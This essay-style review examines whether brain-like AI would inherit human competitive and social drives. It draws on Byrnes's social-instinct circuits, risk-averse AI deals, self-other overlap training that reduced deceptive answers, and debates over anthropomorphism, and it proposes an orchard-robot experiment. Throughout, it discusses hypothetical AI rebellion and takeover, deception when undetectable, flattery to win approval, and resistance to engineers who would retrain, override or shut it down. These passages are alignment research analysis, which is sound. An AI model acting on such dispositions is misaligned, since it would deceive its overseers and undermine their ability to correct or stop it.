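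Thornley replies that an AI can "bank" some of what it wants before a catastrophe, such as by making paperclips. In his example, honest advice leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, while rebelling has a 50% chance of leaving the AI with nothing. Honest advice is still better for the AI if it has at least a 49.5% chance of banking something first, because its chance of ending up with nothing is then below 50%.

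This may keep the AI from rebelling, but people in the example still face a 99% chance of catastrophe. Byrnes also argues that caring about early payments has a downside, because an AI content with those payments might prefer to collect them for advice that merely sounds good.

Some early evidence suggests that developers can train AI models to be risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as if their prompts contained one. The two Gemma models came close to matching copies that did have a description in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

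All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could weaken such deals because an impatient AI has less to lose from forfeiting future wages. The tests involved hypothetical choices, and none of the models had a real opportunity to rebel. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author said he was unsure whether training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse.

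A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that if cautious AI systems rebel only when they are sure to win, people will get no warning from failed attempts. The reply was that people could pay an AI to reveal its unwanted goals, which would warn them without the damage of a failed rebellion.

### What holds human rivals back

Human competitiveness rarely leads to a seizure of power, partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else together. Someone who attacks a rival also risks prison, and if a business cheats its partners, nobody may be willing to deal with it. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is plausibly another major reason. Many people also follow moral norms when nobody is watching, though great power might weaken that habit.

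If an AI were far stronger than humanity, people could not restrain it by matching its power. The law would probably not restrain it either, because courts need someone able to enforce their judgments. Concern for its reputation might restrain it for longer, because it would still have a reason to keep its promises if it needed human partners or if other powerful AI systems were watching how it treated people. If it needed nobody, a bad reputation would not harm it.

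Goldstein compares conflict under an extreme gap in power to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing. Even a weak competitive drive is then dangerous. If the AI loses 1 from sabotage and humans lose 4, sabotage is attractive to the AI only when the strength of its competitive drive, b, is more than 0.25. If greater power reduces the AI's loss to 0.01, a b of just over 0.0025 is enough.

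## Can human social drives be built in without the competitive ones?

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI with no social drives to be a "ruthless sociopath", indifferent to people. He therefore wants to build in some human social drives but leave out those that make people enjoy a rival's misery. Weakening those drives would not be enough if even a very weak competitive drive is dangerous in a powerful AI.

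Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, also recommend copying the brain selectively, keeping only beneficial properties such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. They admit that humans wage war and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and that a naive copy of human neural architecture would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. This comes close to step 3 of the five-step argument, although Anthony Zador co-wrote both this paper and the article against fearing the Terminator.

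In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes justifies starting from humans by arguing that if people can bring about a good future, machines enough like them should be able to as well. If people can't, he thinks we are lost whatever we build. But he warns against copying human instincts slavishly, because an AI won't grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives could lead it to behave differently.

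### One circuit, four rewards

An inborn drive to care about others has to respond to their feelings, which nobody can see directly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests how the brain might detect them. Over a lifetime, Thought Assessors learn which activity in the cortex goes with a person's own pain, tension or pleasure. When a face or voice catches the person's attention, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that fraction of a second probably belongs to the other person, so the same Thought Assessors then indicate how the other person feels.

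Byrnes thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem turns this information into reward. He gives no formula, but the circuit works roughly like this:

reward = f × a × p.

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, and it is negative if they seem upset. The number a is physiological arousal, which is higher when an encounter feels important. The number f is positive if the brain classes the other person as a friend and negative if it classes them as an enemy.

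Changing only the sign of f can make an AI with this circuit spiteful instead of kind. Suppose the AI watches Zoe lose a chess final. She is upset, so p is −4, and a is 1. If Zoe is a friend (f = 1), the AI's reward is −4, and it has a reason to comfort her. If she is an enemy (f = −1), the reward is +4, and it has a reason to hope she loses again. Later Zoe looks at the AI and scowls, which makes p −3. If she is a friend, the reward is −3, and the AI has a reason to win her over. If she is an enemy, the reward is +3, and the AI has a reason to annoy her more.

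Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards, which he describes in *Social drives 1* (2025):

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

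One circuit can produce both columns because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello. At those moments, the other person is usually thinking about you. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have unusually low arousal. Low arousal (a low *a*) would shrink all four rewards but leave hunger at normal strength.

All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he says nobody has yet identified the neurons behind the friend-or-enemy setting. He guesses they form two groups that inhibit each other, like the cells for hunger and fullness. He cites evidence that rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly towards them, but he could not find evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate. Dayu Lin's finding that mice worked for the chance to attack a mouse that habitually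 lost fights is fairly close to such evidence.

A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people's feelings are often more mixed than a single setting allows. A close friend's success can feel more threatening than a stranger's, and a soldier can pity a wounded opponent. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. This could explain the soldier's pity, but it explains envy of a friend less well, because that envy seems to depend on the closeness.

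### Keeping sympathy and approval

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes proposes giving a brain-like AI the sympathy and approval rewards but not the schadenfreude and provocation rewards. The simplest way to do this would be to write the code so that f is always positive.

This would matter most when people and the AI disagree. To show how someone comes to be seen as an enemy, Byrnes describes two sisters whose parents must choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth a little towards "enemy". Byrnes has not worked out the mechanism in detail, but an AI that had it could easily come to see an engineer who wanted to retrain it or switch it off as an enemy. With f fixed above zero, the AI might still resist the engineer, but it would not enjoy her distress.

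Byrnes thinks an AI could stand up to bullies without spite, through sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning. He is less sure that spite can be removed without side effects. The circuit recognises other people's feelings with Thought Assessors that learned from the AI's own feelings, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests that the AI might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or that programmers might find a workaround.

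Even a very low level of spite may be too high for an AI that can harm people while losing almost nothing itself. Using spite only during training would be safer, provided the AI did not learn habits or dislikes that remained after the spite was removed.

One commenter on the notes doubted that the friendly drives can be separated from the hostile ones. He suspected that whatever produces allies in a capable system also produces adversaries, and that such a system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. He didn't explain how this would happen. In Byrnes's design, programmers write the reward function, which includes f, so learning alone could not make f negative. The commenter may still be right about behaviour, because an AI that cares about its friends will sometimes have to oppose whoever threatens them.

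Fixing f also doesn't remove every source of human rivalry. Byrnes thinks a separate "drive to feel feared" makes people seek dominance, and he sees no use for it in a safe AI. Programmers would have to leave out that drive as well.

### Status comes in with approval

Byrnes lists status-seeking, along with bloodlust and teenage angst, among the human traits that an AI probably shouldn't have. Yet in *Social drives 2* (2025), he traces much of status-seeking to the approval reward, which he wants to keep. People who find it rewarding when others think well of them will try to be impressive, but they may also fight over credit, hide their mistakes and tell important people what they want to hear.

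Byrnes thinks that prestige is a by-product of wanting approval. If you bring Zoe good news, he thinks that her pleasure at the news is your reward, and that your standing with her rises incidentally. Some theorists would say instead that you do it to raise your standing. Byrnes considers this a minor dispute because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

An AI that wanted to outrank others would gain whenever a user thought less of a rival, but one that wanted the user's approval would gain only from the user's opinion of it. Ten assistants have no reason to undermine one another if the user can admire them all at once, but if there is a single prize, each does better when the others fail. A reward for approval is therefore not a competitive drive, though it can produce much the same behaviour when praise is scarce.

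It can also produce aggression. Byrnes gives the example of Carol, who admires Doris, who values honesty. Everyone has noticed that people get angry with those who do what they dislike, so Carol can show Doris that she values honesty too by attacking Ella for lying. Carol may not need to feel angry to do this. An AI without the provocation reward could learn to punish people in the same way if it lived among people who admired punishment.

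Byrnes argues that the brain has no inborn status goal, so a programmer can't solve this by deleting one. As with the mouse that flees from birds, the genes can't specify in advance which cells in the cortex will come to represent status. The inborn circuits can respond to signals such as arousal, pain or goosebumps, but they can't recognize saxophones, chess titles or job promotions.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* challenges this view. Many men find certain bodily features attractive even in a woman they know to be infertile, which suggests that evolution gave them a list of visible signs to look for. Nobody can write a similar list for status, because its signs vary between subcultures and keep changing, so people seem to want prestige itself.

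Byrnes can explain a vague desire for prestige by the way inborn reactions spread to new situations. A brainstem circuit can detect a large spider but not one hiding behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, closing your eyes would end the discomfort. But Thought Assessors learn to set off the same reaction at the thought of a spider nearby. In the same way, a reward first triggered by smiling faces could spread to an anonymous compliment online, and from there to almost anything that people admire. A desire for prestige could therefore grow from a simple circuit, though this doesn't rule out a more specific inborn drive that nobody has found.

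Removing status-seeking means controlling what the AI learns to be proud of. Byrnes compares two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine expert. Bob might copy friends who admire wine experts, or he might love wine, come to admire others who know about it, and then take pride in being like them.

Byrnes distrusts making an AI want human approval. A person may approve both when the AI is honest and when it only seems honest, so the AI would probably learn to seek approval by any means that works. Byrnes therefore prefers to give it a strong dislike of being confused, which he hopes would grow, as he thinks it did in him, into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He would ask such an AI to study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people their options. He calls this his favourite plan but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

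Nobody has built an AI with human social drives but without the competitive ones. Software can already detect faces and speech, which would help direct the AI's attention to people. Programmers could let it learn sympathy by watching videos and approval by talking with chosen people. But the reward function would also need to recognise the AI's learned concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards having programmers search for those concepts inside the AI and label them. He says a complete working model of human emotions would help but does not exist.

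### Whom would the AI care about?

Byrnes worries first that an AI might feel sympathy for the wrong things. Human brains seem to recognise other people by their faces, voices and ways of moving, and the resulting sympathy is uneven. Most people feel nothing for bacteria, and they disagree about flies. An AI might care too little about humans, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Sympathy even creates a reason to care less. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, and looking away can end the unpleasantness faster than helping. Byrnes lists five ways in which people avoid sympathy:

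- They don't think about the sufferer.
- They stop seeing the sufferer as a person.
- They decide that the sufferer is an enemy.
- They treat the sufferer as unimportant.
- They persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine.

A permanently positive f blocks only the third. If the AI treats Zoe as unimportant, a approaches zero, and if it believes she is happy, p is positive however miserable she is. Either way, the AI would neglect her without hostility.

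The commenter who doubted that the friendly and hostile drives can be separated also worried about sympathy that fades with distance, which could lead an AI to care far more about one country than about the rest. Suppose the AI gives the feelings of that country's citizens a weight of 1 and those of foreigners a weight of 0.1. If a project makes 100 citizens better off by 1 point each and 500 foreigners worse off by 1 point each, the AI values it at 100 − 50 = 50. It therefore goes ahead, acting as an adversary to those foreigners even though it never classed them as enemies.

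### Would it behave well if nobody could punish it?

People usually follow norms around others who can catch and shame them. A superintelligence might not face that risk. Byrnes wavered on this for a long time and presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that this deters him because he could actually get caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

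The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. The cartoon character doesn't exist, so they have no reason to brainwash it. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and real consequences, since people in isolation become unstable and power corrupts. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Perhaps engineers could also adjust whatever makes humans need that contact.

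The pessimist doubts it because training poses a dilemma. Suppose people label an AI's statements as honest or dishonest, and the AI learns to feel good or bad about them accordingly. If the labelling continues, the AI will eventually discuss technologies that people don't understand, and the labels will no longer be reliable. If the labelling stops, the AI's picture of the world will keep changing until the feelings it learned no longer apply to the right things. Byrnes thinks both options are bad but leans towards continued labelling, because humans already live with its problems.

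The optimist's best reply also comes from Byrnes's own behaviour. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he readily disagrees with people in public even when he knows it will annoy them. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, he would do the reverse. He concludes that he cares about being honest and correct, and that such virtues can survive a huge imbalance of power, though only if the AI develops in the right way.

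This evidence is thin because it comes from one man's view of his own motives, and he has never had the power to deceive everyone safely. The same commenter suggested that even his readiness to disagree may rest on an expectation that others will eventually agree with him. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes claims only that approval restrains people "at least in the short term" when they are sure that nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and still feeling anxious at first, despite knowing that the spider can't escape. An AI could have years to get used to knowing that nobody will find out, and the restraint might fade.

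Byrnes is more convincing when he distinguishes virtue from caution. A ruthless AI held back only by fear of getting caught would wait for a plan that could not fail.

### Could sympathy crowd out honesty and respect?

Sympathy is a desire for an outcome, that people feel pleasure and don't suffer. Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss. Approval should counteract this, because it leads people to respect one another's wishes and take pride in following norms. His third concern is that the desire for an outcome might eventually outweigh approval.

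Suppose drugging someone by force would raise their pleasure from 3 to 10, but violating their wishes would lower the AI's pride by 5. If the AI gives their pleasure a weight of 0.5, it gains 3.5 and loses 5, so it leaves them alone. With a weight of 1, it gains 7 and still loses only 5, so it drugs them. Byrnes's optimist argues that some weight must make sympathy strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it overrides everything else. The pessimist agrees but notes that nobody knows what that weight is.

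The right setting may also change as the AI becomes more powerful. If it invents a drug that raises pleasure to 100, the AI gains 48.5 at a weight of 0.5, so that weight is no longer safe and would have to be below about 0.05. Pride would have to grow with the AI's abilities to keep the balance.

The pessimist also describes a subtler route, in which an AI that never broke a norm might slowly change the norms until people accepted the drug. The optimist replies that an AI that cared about people's wishes would notice this pattern and object to it, since a virtuous AI can think ahead. Byrnes ends up thinking the problem is solvable in principle but could easily occur in practice.

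### Other ways to copy human values

Byrnes starts from a theory of the circuits, but researchers could instead try to infer the brain's rewards from data. Mineault and colleagues discuss combining inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, with comparisons between species and neural networks trained on the brain's tasks. They say many of the proposals they review are still "in embryonic form".

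Several different rewards could often explain the same behaviour. If two robots race for the best tree in an orchard with little fruit, an observer can't tell whether each wants fruit (F) or wants more fruit than the other (F − G). The observer would have to watch them where fruit is plentiful and see whether one tips over the other's basket. Human rewards are harder to infer because people also make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't work out both what someone wants and how irrational they are from behaviour alone. A man who ruins himself to take revenge may value revenge that highly, or he may have misjudged the consequences. Brain recordings might help to decide between such explanations.

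Even if researchers could infer perfectly what people want, the result would include spiteful desires, and they would still have to choose which desires to copy.

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay argue that human values combine motives shared by all mammals with human intelligence and thousands of years of culture. They suggest that an AI that began with the mammalian motives might need less data to learn the rest. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals. These include care and play but also rage, so this starting point includes hostility, as the human brain does. Sarma and Hay did not build a system to test their proposal.

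Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues at the company AE Studio trained language models to represent themselves and others more alike. They gave each model pairs of similar sentences, one about the model and one about another person, and adjusted it to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two. They then told it a story in which a burglar asks the model which room to search for an expensive object they both want. In results published in 2024, the share of misleading answers fell after training from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion.

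Only this route has an experimental result on AI behaviour, and the test story does involve a rival. But a model that tells Bob the truth may not care about him. It may have partly confused his goal with its own, or learned to answer this type of question plainly. The test also measured only honesty, so it doesn't show whether a model would enjoy Bob's failure or accept a loss to cause it.

A dispute about empathy raises further doubt about whether the effect would last in a brain-like AI. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally, because a system that learns to predict its own rewards will also react to similar situations involving others. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. An orchard robot might at first react to fruit landing in another robot's basket as if the fruit were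 its own, but it would soon learn the difference because it gets no points for that fruit. To counter this, training would have to keep making self and other look alike, or the reward function would have to directly reward the robot for the other's success, as Byrnes's sympathy reward is meant to do.

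## How much does resemblance to a brain reveal about an AI's motives?

Plans to give an AI human social drives, and fears that it would inherit competitive ones, both rest on the assumption that knowledge of human motives applies to a machine built like a human brain. Critics often call this anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a natural tendency to project human-like qualities onto things that aren't human. It is plainly a mistake to think a car is sulking, but the comparison with humans may be justified when a machine really does copy part of the brain.

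### The case for reasoning from humans

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made the fullest case for comparing brain-like AI to people in their 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and neuromorphic AGI would do this by imitating the essential computations of human cognition. Jilk and his co-authors argue that because its designers would work from theories of human thought, those theories should also help predict its behaviour. They don't claim this for other kinds of AI.

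The paper uses "neuromorphic" so broadly that a note describes Google DeepMind as working mainly with neuromorphic deep learning methods. The argument is much weaker for ordinary deep learning than for a close copy of the brain.

Jilk and colleagues also argue that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for a mind to develop. These drives, like hunger, operate before concepts and language. A baby, for example, seeks company before it knows what company is, and so hears people talk. If drives shape how a mind grows, then intelligence and goals can't be combined as freely as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

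This argument supports a drive to seek people out, but not a drive to outrank them. A baby drawn to faces and voices could learn to speak without caring about competition. Language models are also a problem for the argument, because they learned language from text without needing company, although a brain-like AI might learn differently.

Under the paper's safety measures, which follow from its view of drives, developers would build in caregiving, affiliation and cooperation, and surround the young AI with varied, kind people who set good moral examples. They would also make rewards less satisfying with repetition, as food is after a large meal. If the first victory brought 1 point and each later one brought half as much as the one before, even an endless series would total only 2 points. An AI with that reward would have little reason to seize a country in order to play more chess. But hunger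 returns, and if the appetite for victory also returned every day, the AI might still want to secure opponents for the future.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) presents the proposal alongside objections by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that an emulated person may not stay as moral as the original and that a looser copy could be even more dangerous. Jilk and colleagues reply that it will be hard to prove anything about any type of AGI. That fairly answers anyone who demands proof only from brain-like designs, but it doesn't show that those designs are safer.

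In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk later called his approach a "devil you know" strategy. He wants developers to copy the brain throughout and rear the AI like a child. He thinks its values would be many-sided and changeable, whereas people call a person with one uncontested goal a sociopath. He concedes that nobody could know its goals in advance, just as parents can't know what their children will want as adults. He also expects it to take some control over human behaviour and institutions so that it could prevent nuclear war, an outcome many people would want to avoid because of the control it gives the AI.

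A commenter on the essay pointed out that a mind can closely resemble a typical human mind and still be paranoid. Human institutions cope with this because sane people are more common and can remove a deluded colleague, but an AI might think much faster than anyone able to remove it.

Mineault and colleagues list two advantages among Bostrom's reasons for preferring brain simulations: people should be able to understand them, and they should have values similar to ours. These advantages are separate, since understanding a jealous colleague helps people predict what he will do but doesn't make him kind. Mineault's team add that people might not understand a simulation if it ran much faster than a person.

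### Why Herd changed his mind

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd writes that he still accepts much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He only half accepted those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

He gives two reasons in a comment below the post. A human-like AI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, it wouldn't share the society that is part of why people behave well.

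Another commenter had argued that slavery and the genocide of Native Americans came from false beliefs, not psychopathy. Herd thinks psychopathy, false belief and self-interest work together. Some instigators are psychopaths, and many ordinary people persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human. Others recognise that this is false but go along because their families would suffer if they refused. A third participant replied that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. The same instincts might therefore make an AI behave better or worse than people, depending on its surroundings.

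Herd still compares AI with humans, but now mainly to explain the danger. He expects advanced AI to be competent, pursue goals, understand its situation and sometimes deceive, as people do, but without the instincts that usually make people safe. This view is reasonably consistent, since competence and planning probably come with general intelligence, while kindness seems to depend on particular inborn circuits. But if prosocial instincts are unlikely to appear unless someone copies the right circuits, a love of beating rivals should be unlikely too.

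### Sound and unsound comparisons

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, thinks AI safety research has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", which assumes that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. An animal has one body and one viewpoint, performs one sequence of actions, and comes from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. AI systems could be like that but don't have to be. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler extended the criticism to the "rational agent" of economics and AI theory, which he thinks is really an idealised human. He prefers to think of advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing its own task.

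His warning has less force against an AI that engineers deliberately model on a brain. But even a faithful copy of the cortex could run as a thousand instances, or stop overnight and start again without loss, which no animal can do. Anyone who infers from the copied cortex that the AI shares an animal's whole way of life is assuming similarities that the engineers didn't build.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject anthropomorphic arguments even when they support their own side. Their example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is the claim that AIs will take revenge because people made them work hard without pay. In an older passage, Yudkowsky asks whether programmers would really write code, line by line, that makes an AI hate them when it detects its low status. In humans, natural selection built that response. This is a good objection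 to expecting such hatred from an AI whose programmers write all its reactions, but it is weaker for an AI with a copied hypothalamus, which could contain the response without anyone having written or noticed it.

Byrnes quotes that passage in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, where he distinguishes an easy argument for a human-like AI's safety from a hard one. The easy argument is that the AI is within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard argument requires explaining how inborn drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and then showing that a particular design will turn out well. Byrnes thinks only the hard one will be available, because the AI won't grow up in a human body and might have ten times as many neurons as a brain can hold.

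Byrnes also doesn't expect greater intelligence to make up the difference. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, was also brilliant, but Byrnes plainly thinks he was not a good person.

A loving upbringing can't replace missing social drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families from birth, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Byrnes notes that Jilk's team avoid this mistake, because they would install social drives before raising the AI among people. He thinks such an upbringing would probably work, but he doubts it is necessary. An AI that keeps learning will spend most of its life in the wider world, and its habits will come to depend on its reward function and on what works there. Its upbringing could still matter if it took irreversible steps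 early, such as rewriting its own code.

In an online discussion, Byrnes also called it a "giant red flag" if a comparison between humans and AI holds for typical people but fails for psychopaths or people with autism. For instance, it is wrong to argue that a clever AI would stop hurting people once it realised that doing so is bad, because high-functioning sociopaths often understand morality very well but aren't motivated by it. Byrnes does accept that an AI could pursue power single-mindedly, as some humans do. The human example shows that such a motive is possible, but predicting it in an AI requires a reason to expect it there.

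### Other guides to future AI

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses three "anchors" for predicting future AI: humans, current AI systems, and a thought experiment about what a perfect optimiser would do. Current systems are a poor guide to abilities that appear only at larger scale. The thought experiment leads to the correct prediction that seeking power helps with many goals, but it leaves out most of what researchers know about how real neural networks learn.

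One commenter replied that an artificial system that thinks belongs to a class containing humans and almost nothing else. He added that people who expected human-like AI had correctly foreseen that neural networks would succeed and would need long training. Steinhardt answered that humans are a single data point, and that most people probably give it too much weight because intuitions about humans already shape how they imagine intelligent machines.

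The three anchors lead to different predictions about rivalry. A perfect optimiser takes a rival's fruit when it needs fruit and otherwise leaves the rival alone. Whether current language models cooperate or attack depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Only the human comparison suggests that an AI might accept a loss just to see someone else lose more. Researchers testing for an inherited competitive drive should therefore look for this behaviour.

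The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, asks how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous if it pursued them with superhuman power. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize control. An AI with very strange motives could still refuse to do these things. He notes that image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, yet are reliable enough for many uses.

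People find it harder to predict how strange motives will apply in a new situation, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AI that is smarter than people. Still, his argument removes a common reason for wanting AI to resemble humans. A machine might not need human feelings to reliably leave its off switch alone, and having many of them might not be enough to ensure that it does.

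He also wants people to judge likeness by overall behaviour rather than by whether the internal mechanisms match. That works for situations researchers have tested. But for a situation nobody can test safely, such as one where an AI could defeat humanity, they need to know which internal mechanisms caused the earlier behaviour.

### Five tests for an argument from resemblance

Taken together, these writers imply five questions for anyone who argues that an AI will have some trait because brains have it:

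1. Which part of the brain does the AI copy? "Brain-like" can mean anything from a learning rule to a whole emulation.
2. Does that part cause the trait in brains?
3. Does the AI also copy the part's usual inputs and surroundings?
4. Does the trait appear when the part is present and go when someone removes it?
5. Could a simpler cause explain the behaviour?

The neuroscience of hunger is an example of a good answer to the second question. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a group of hypothalamic neurons that create the feeling of hunger and make food rewarding. The same neurons also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Neuroscientists can explain what these neurons do and why, and Byrnes wants equally detailed accounts of the social drives. The example also suggests that engineers who copy a circuit for one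 effect may get several others.

When Lin's team stimulated the attack circuit of a mouse alone in its cage, very little happened. A copied circuit might likewise do little until the AI met something the circuit classed as a rival.

### A cortex-like learner with a written reward

Suppose an AI has a learning system that works like the cortex and a reward function written by its programmers. It gets points for better solar cells and, early in training, for satisfying its curiosity. Does its resemblance to a brain suggest that it will want to beat other AIs or people?

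The AI copies the brain's way of learning but not the hypothalamus, which mice seem to need in order to find attacking rewarding. At most, it might inherit persistence. Its inputs are also very different, since it receives laboratory measurements, while an animal's cortex receives hormones, hunger signals and information from a lifetime of encounters with rivals.

Nobody has built this machine, so the fourth question has no answer yet. As for the fifth, if the AI took laboratory time from another team's AI, the simplest explanation would be that it needed the time.

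One argument against this verdict comes from the commenter who defended human comparisons. In an exchange with Byrnes, he claimed that the brain's main learning system seeks "empowerment", making future events depend as much as possible on one's own actions. Researchers can measure empowerment in bits. If a robot has four actions and each reliably leads to a different result, it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a supervisor overrides the robot so that all four actions lead to the same result, it has 0 bits.

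On this view, children seek status because it gives them influence over other people, and no separate social drive is needed to explain this behavior. A cortex-like learner would then seek status too, even if its builders copied nothing from the hypothalamus.

Byrnes replied that people take revenge because they crave it, sometimes at the expense of everything else they want, and not because they once worked out that it was useful. The commenter agreed that anger is inborn but answered that revenge is ordinary planning under its influence. Although they disagree about status, neither gives a reason to expect a solar-cell AI to be vengeful if it has no circuit for anger.

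If the commenter is right about empowerment, this AI might well resist its supervisors because they can override it, which would make it a possible adversary. But it would gain nothing from a rival's misfortune if its own influence stayed the same, so the tests give no reason to expect a competitive drive.

### An experiment with four robots

An experiment could separate an inherited drive from the two main alternatives, an instrumental goal and imitation of human text. It would use a simulated orchard and four kinds of robot:

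- A cortex-like learner rewarded only for its own fruit, F.
- The same learner with an extra reward from a simulated copy of a mouse's attack circuit.
- The same learner with the reward F − G, where G is the other robot's fruit. This one checks that the experiment can detect a competitive drive at all.
- A language model that controls a robot and also earns reward for F.

First, the researchers make fruit scarce, so that tipping over another robot's basket helps a robot gather more. Then they make fruit plentiful and let each robot give up c of its own fruits to destroy L of another robot's. The other robot is about to leave for good and nobody is watching, so the attack can't frighten anyone or bring a later benefit.

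If b is the strength of a competitive drive, as in the earlier model of rivalry, a robot should accept the bargain when bL > c, or b > c/L. If L is 4, a robot that gives up 1 fruit but refuses to give up 2 has a b between 0.25 and 0.5.

A robot that learned to tip baskets during the shortage may keep doing so for a while out of habit, so the researchers should let it continue learning. If the robot tipped baskets only to get fruit, the tipping should fade, because each attack now leaves it with less fruit. If it has a competitive drive, the tipping should continue, because each attack still brings reward.

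Next, the researchers remove the copied circuit from some robots and replace it in others with a scrambled version that has the same number of connections. If robots with the scrambled version also attack, the cause is probably the extra noise rather than the circuit's design. Some robots should train without the circuit from the start, because robots that lose it later may keep habits they learned with it.

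Finally, they give the language model the same choices and payoffs but replace words such as "rival" and "basket" with meaningless labels.

| Explanation | Harm brings more fruit | Harm only costs fruit | Copied circuit removed | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited drive | Attacks | Keeps attacking | Attacks fade | No change |
| Instrumental goal | Attacks | Stops after more learning | No change | No change |
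| Imitation of human text | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Does not apply | Attacks change |

If the robot with the copied circuit gives up reward to harm others and the plain learner doesn't, then copying that circuit passes on the drive but copying the learning system does not. This would support the fear only for AI that includes such circuits.

It would be far more worrying if the plain learner also kept paying. The researchers would first have to rule out incomplete learning and curiosity about what a falling basket does. If neither explained the behaviour, the result would suggest that cortex-like learning can produce rivalry by itself, and that leaving out the hypothalamus would not be enough to prevent it.

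Perhaps only the F − G robot would work for a chance to attack. That result would be evidence against inheritance only if the copied circuit worked properly, because missing hormones or smells could also keep it inactive. Before the experiment, the researchers should check that the circuit's simulated cells respond to males and females as the living cells do. They should also copy the circuit from a mouse that would work for a chance to attack, since many of Lin's males would not.

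If a language model attacks an opponent called a "rival" but leaves alone one with a meaningless label, and the rewards are the same in both cases, it is probably continuing a familiar kind of story. If it attacks both, even when doing so lowers its own reward, then its training has given it a more stable tendency to attack. Comparing it with a model trained on text without stories of rivalry would help show whether that tendency came from the stories.

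Each kind of robot would need many training runs from different random starting points. If none of 20 trained robots gives something up to harm another, the true proportion that would could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 robots, the limit falls to about 3%.

Researchers could build simple versions of three of the four robots with existing methods. The fourth, with the copied attack circuit, is harder because nobody has a working model of the mouse hypothalamus that includes its chemistry. A version based on the fruit fly's wiring diagram may be possible sooner.
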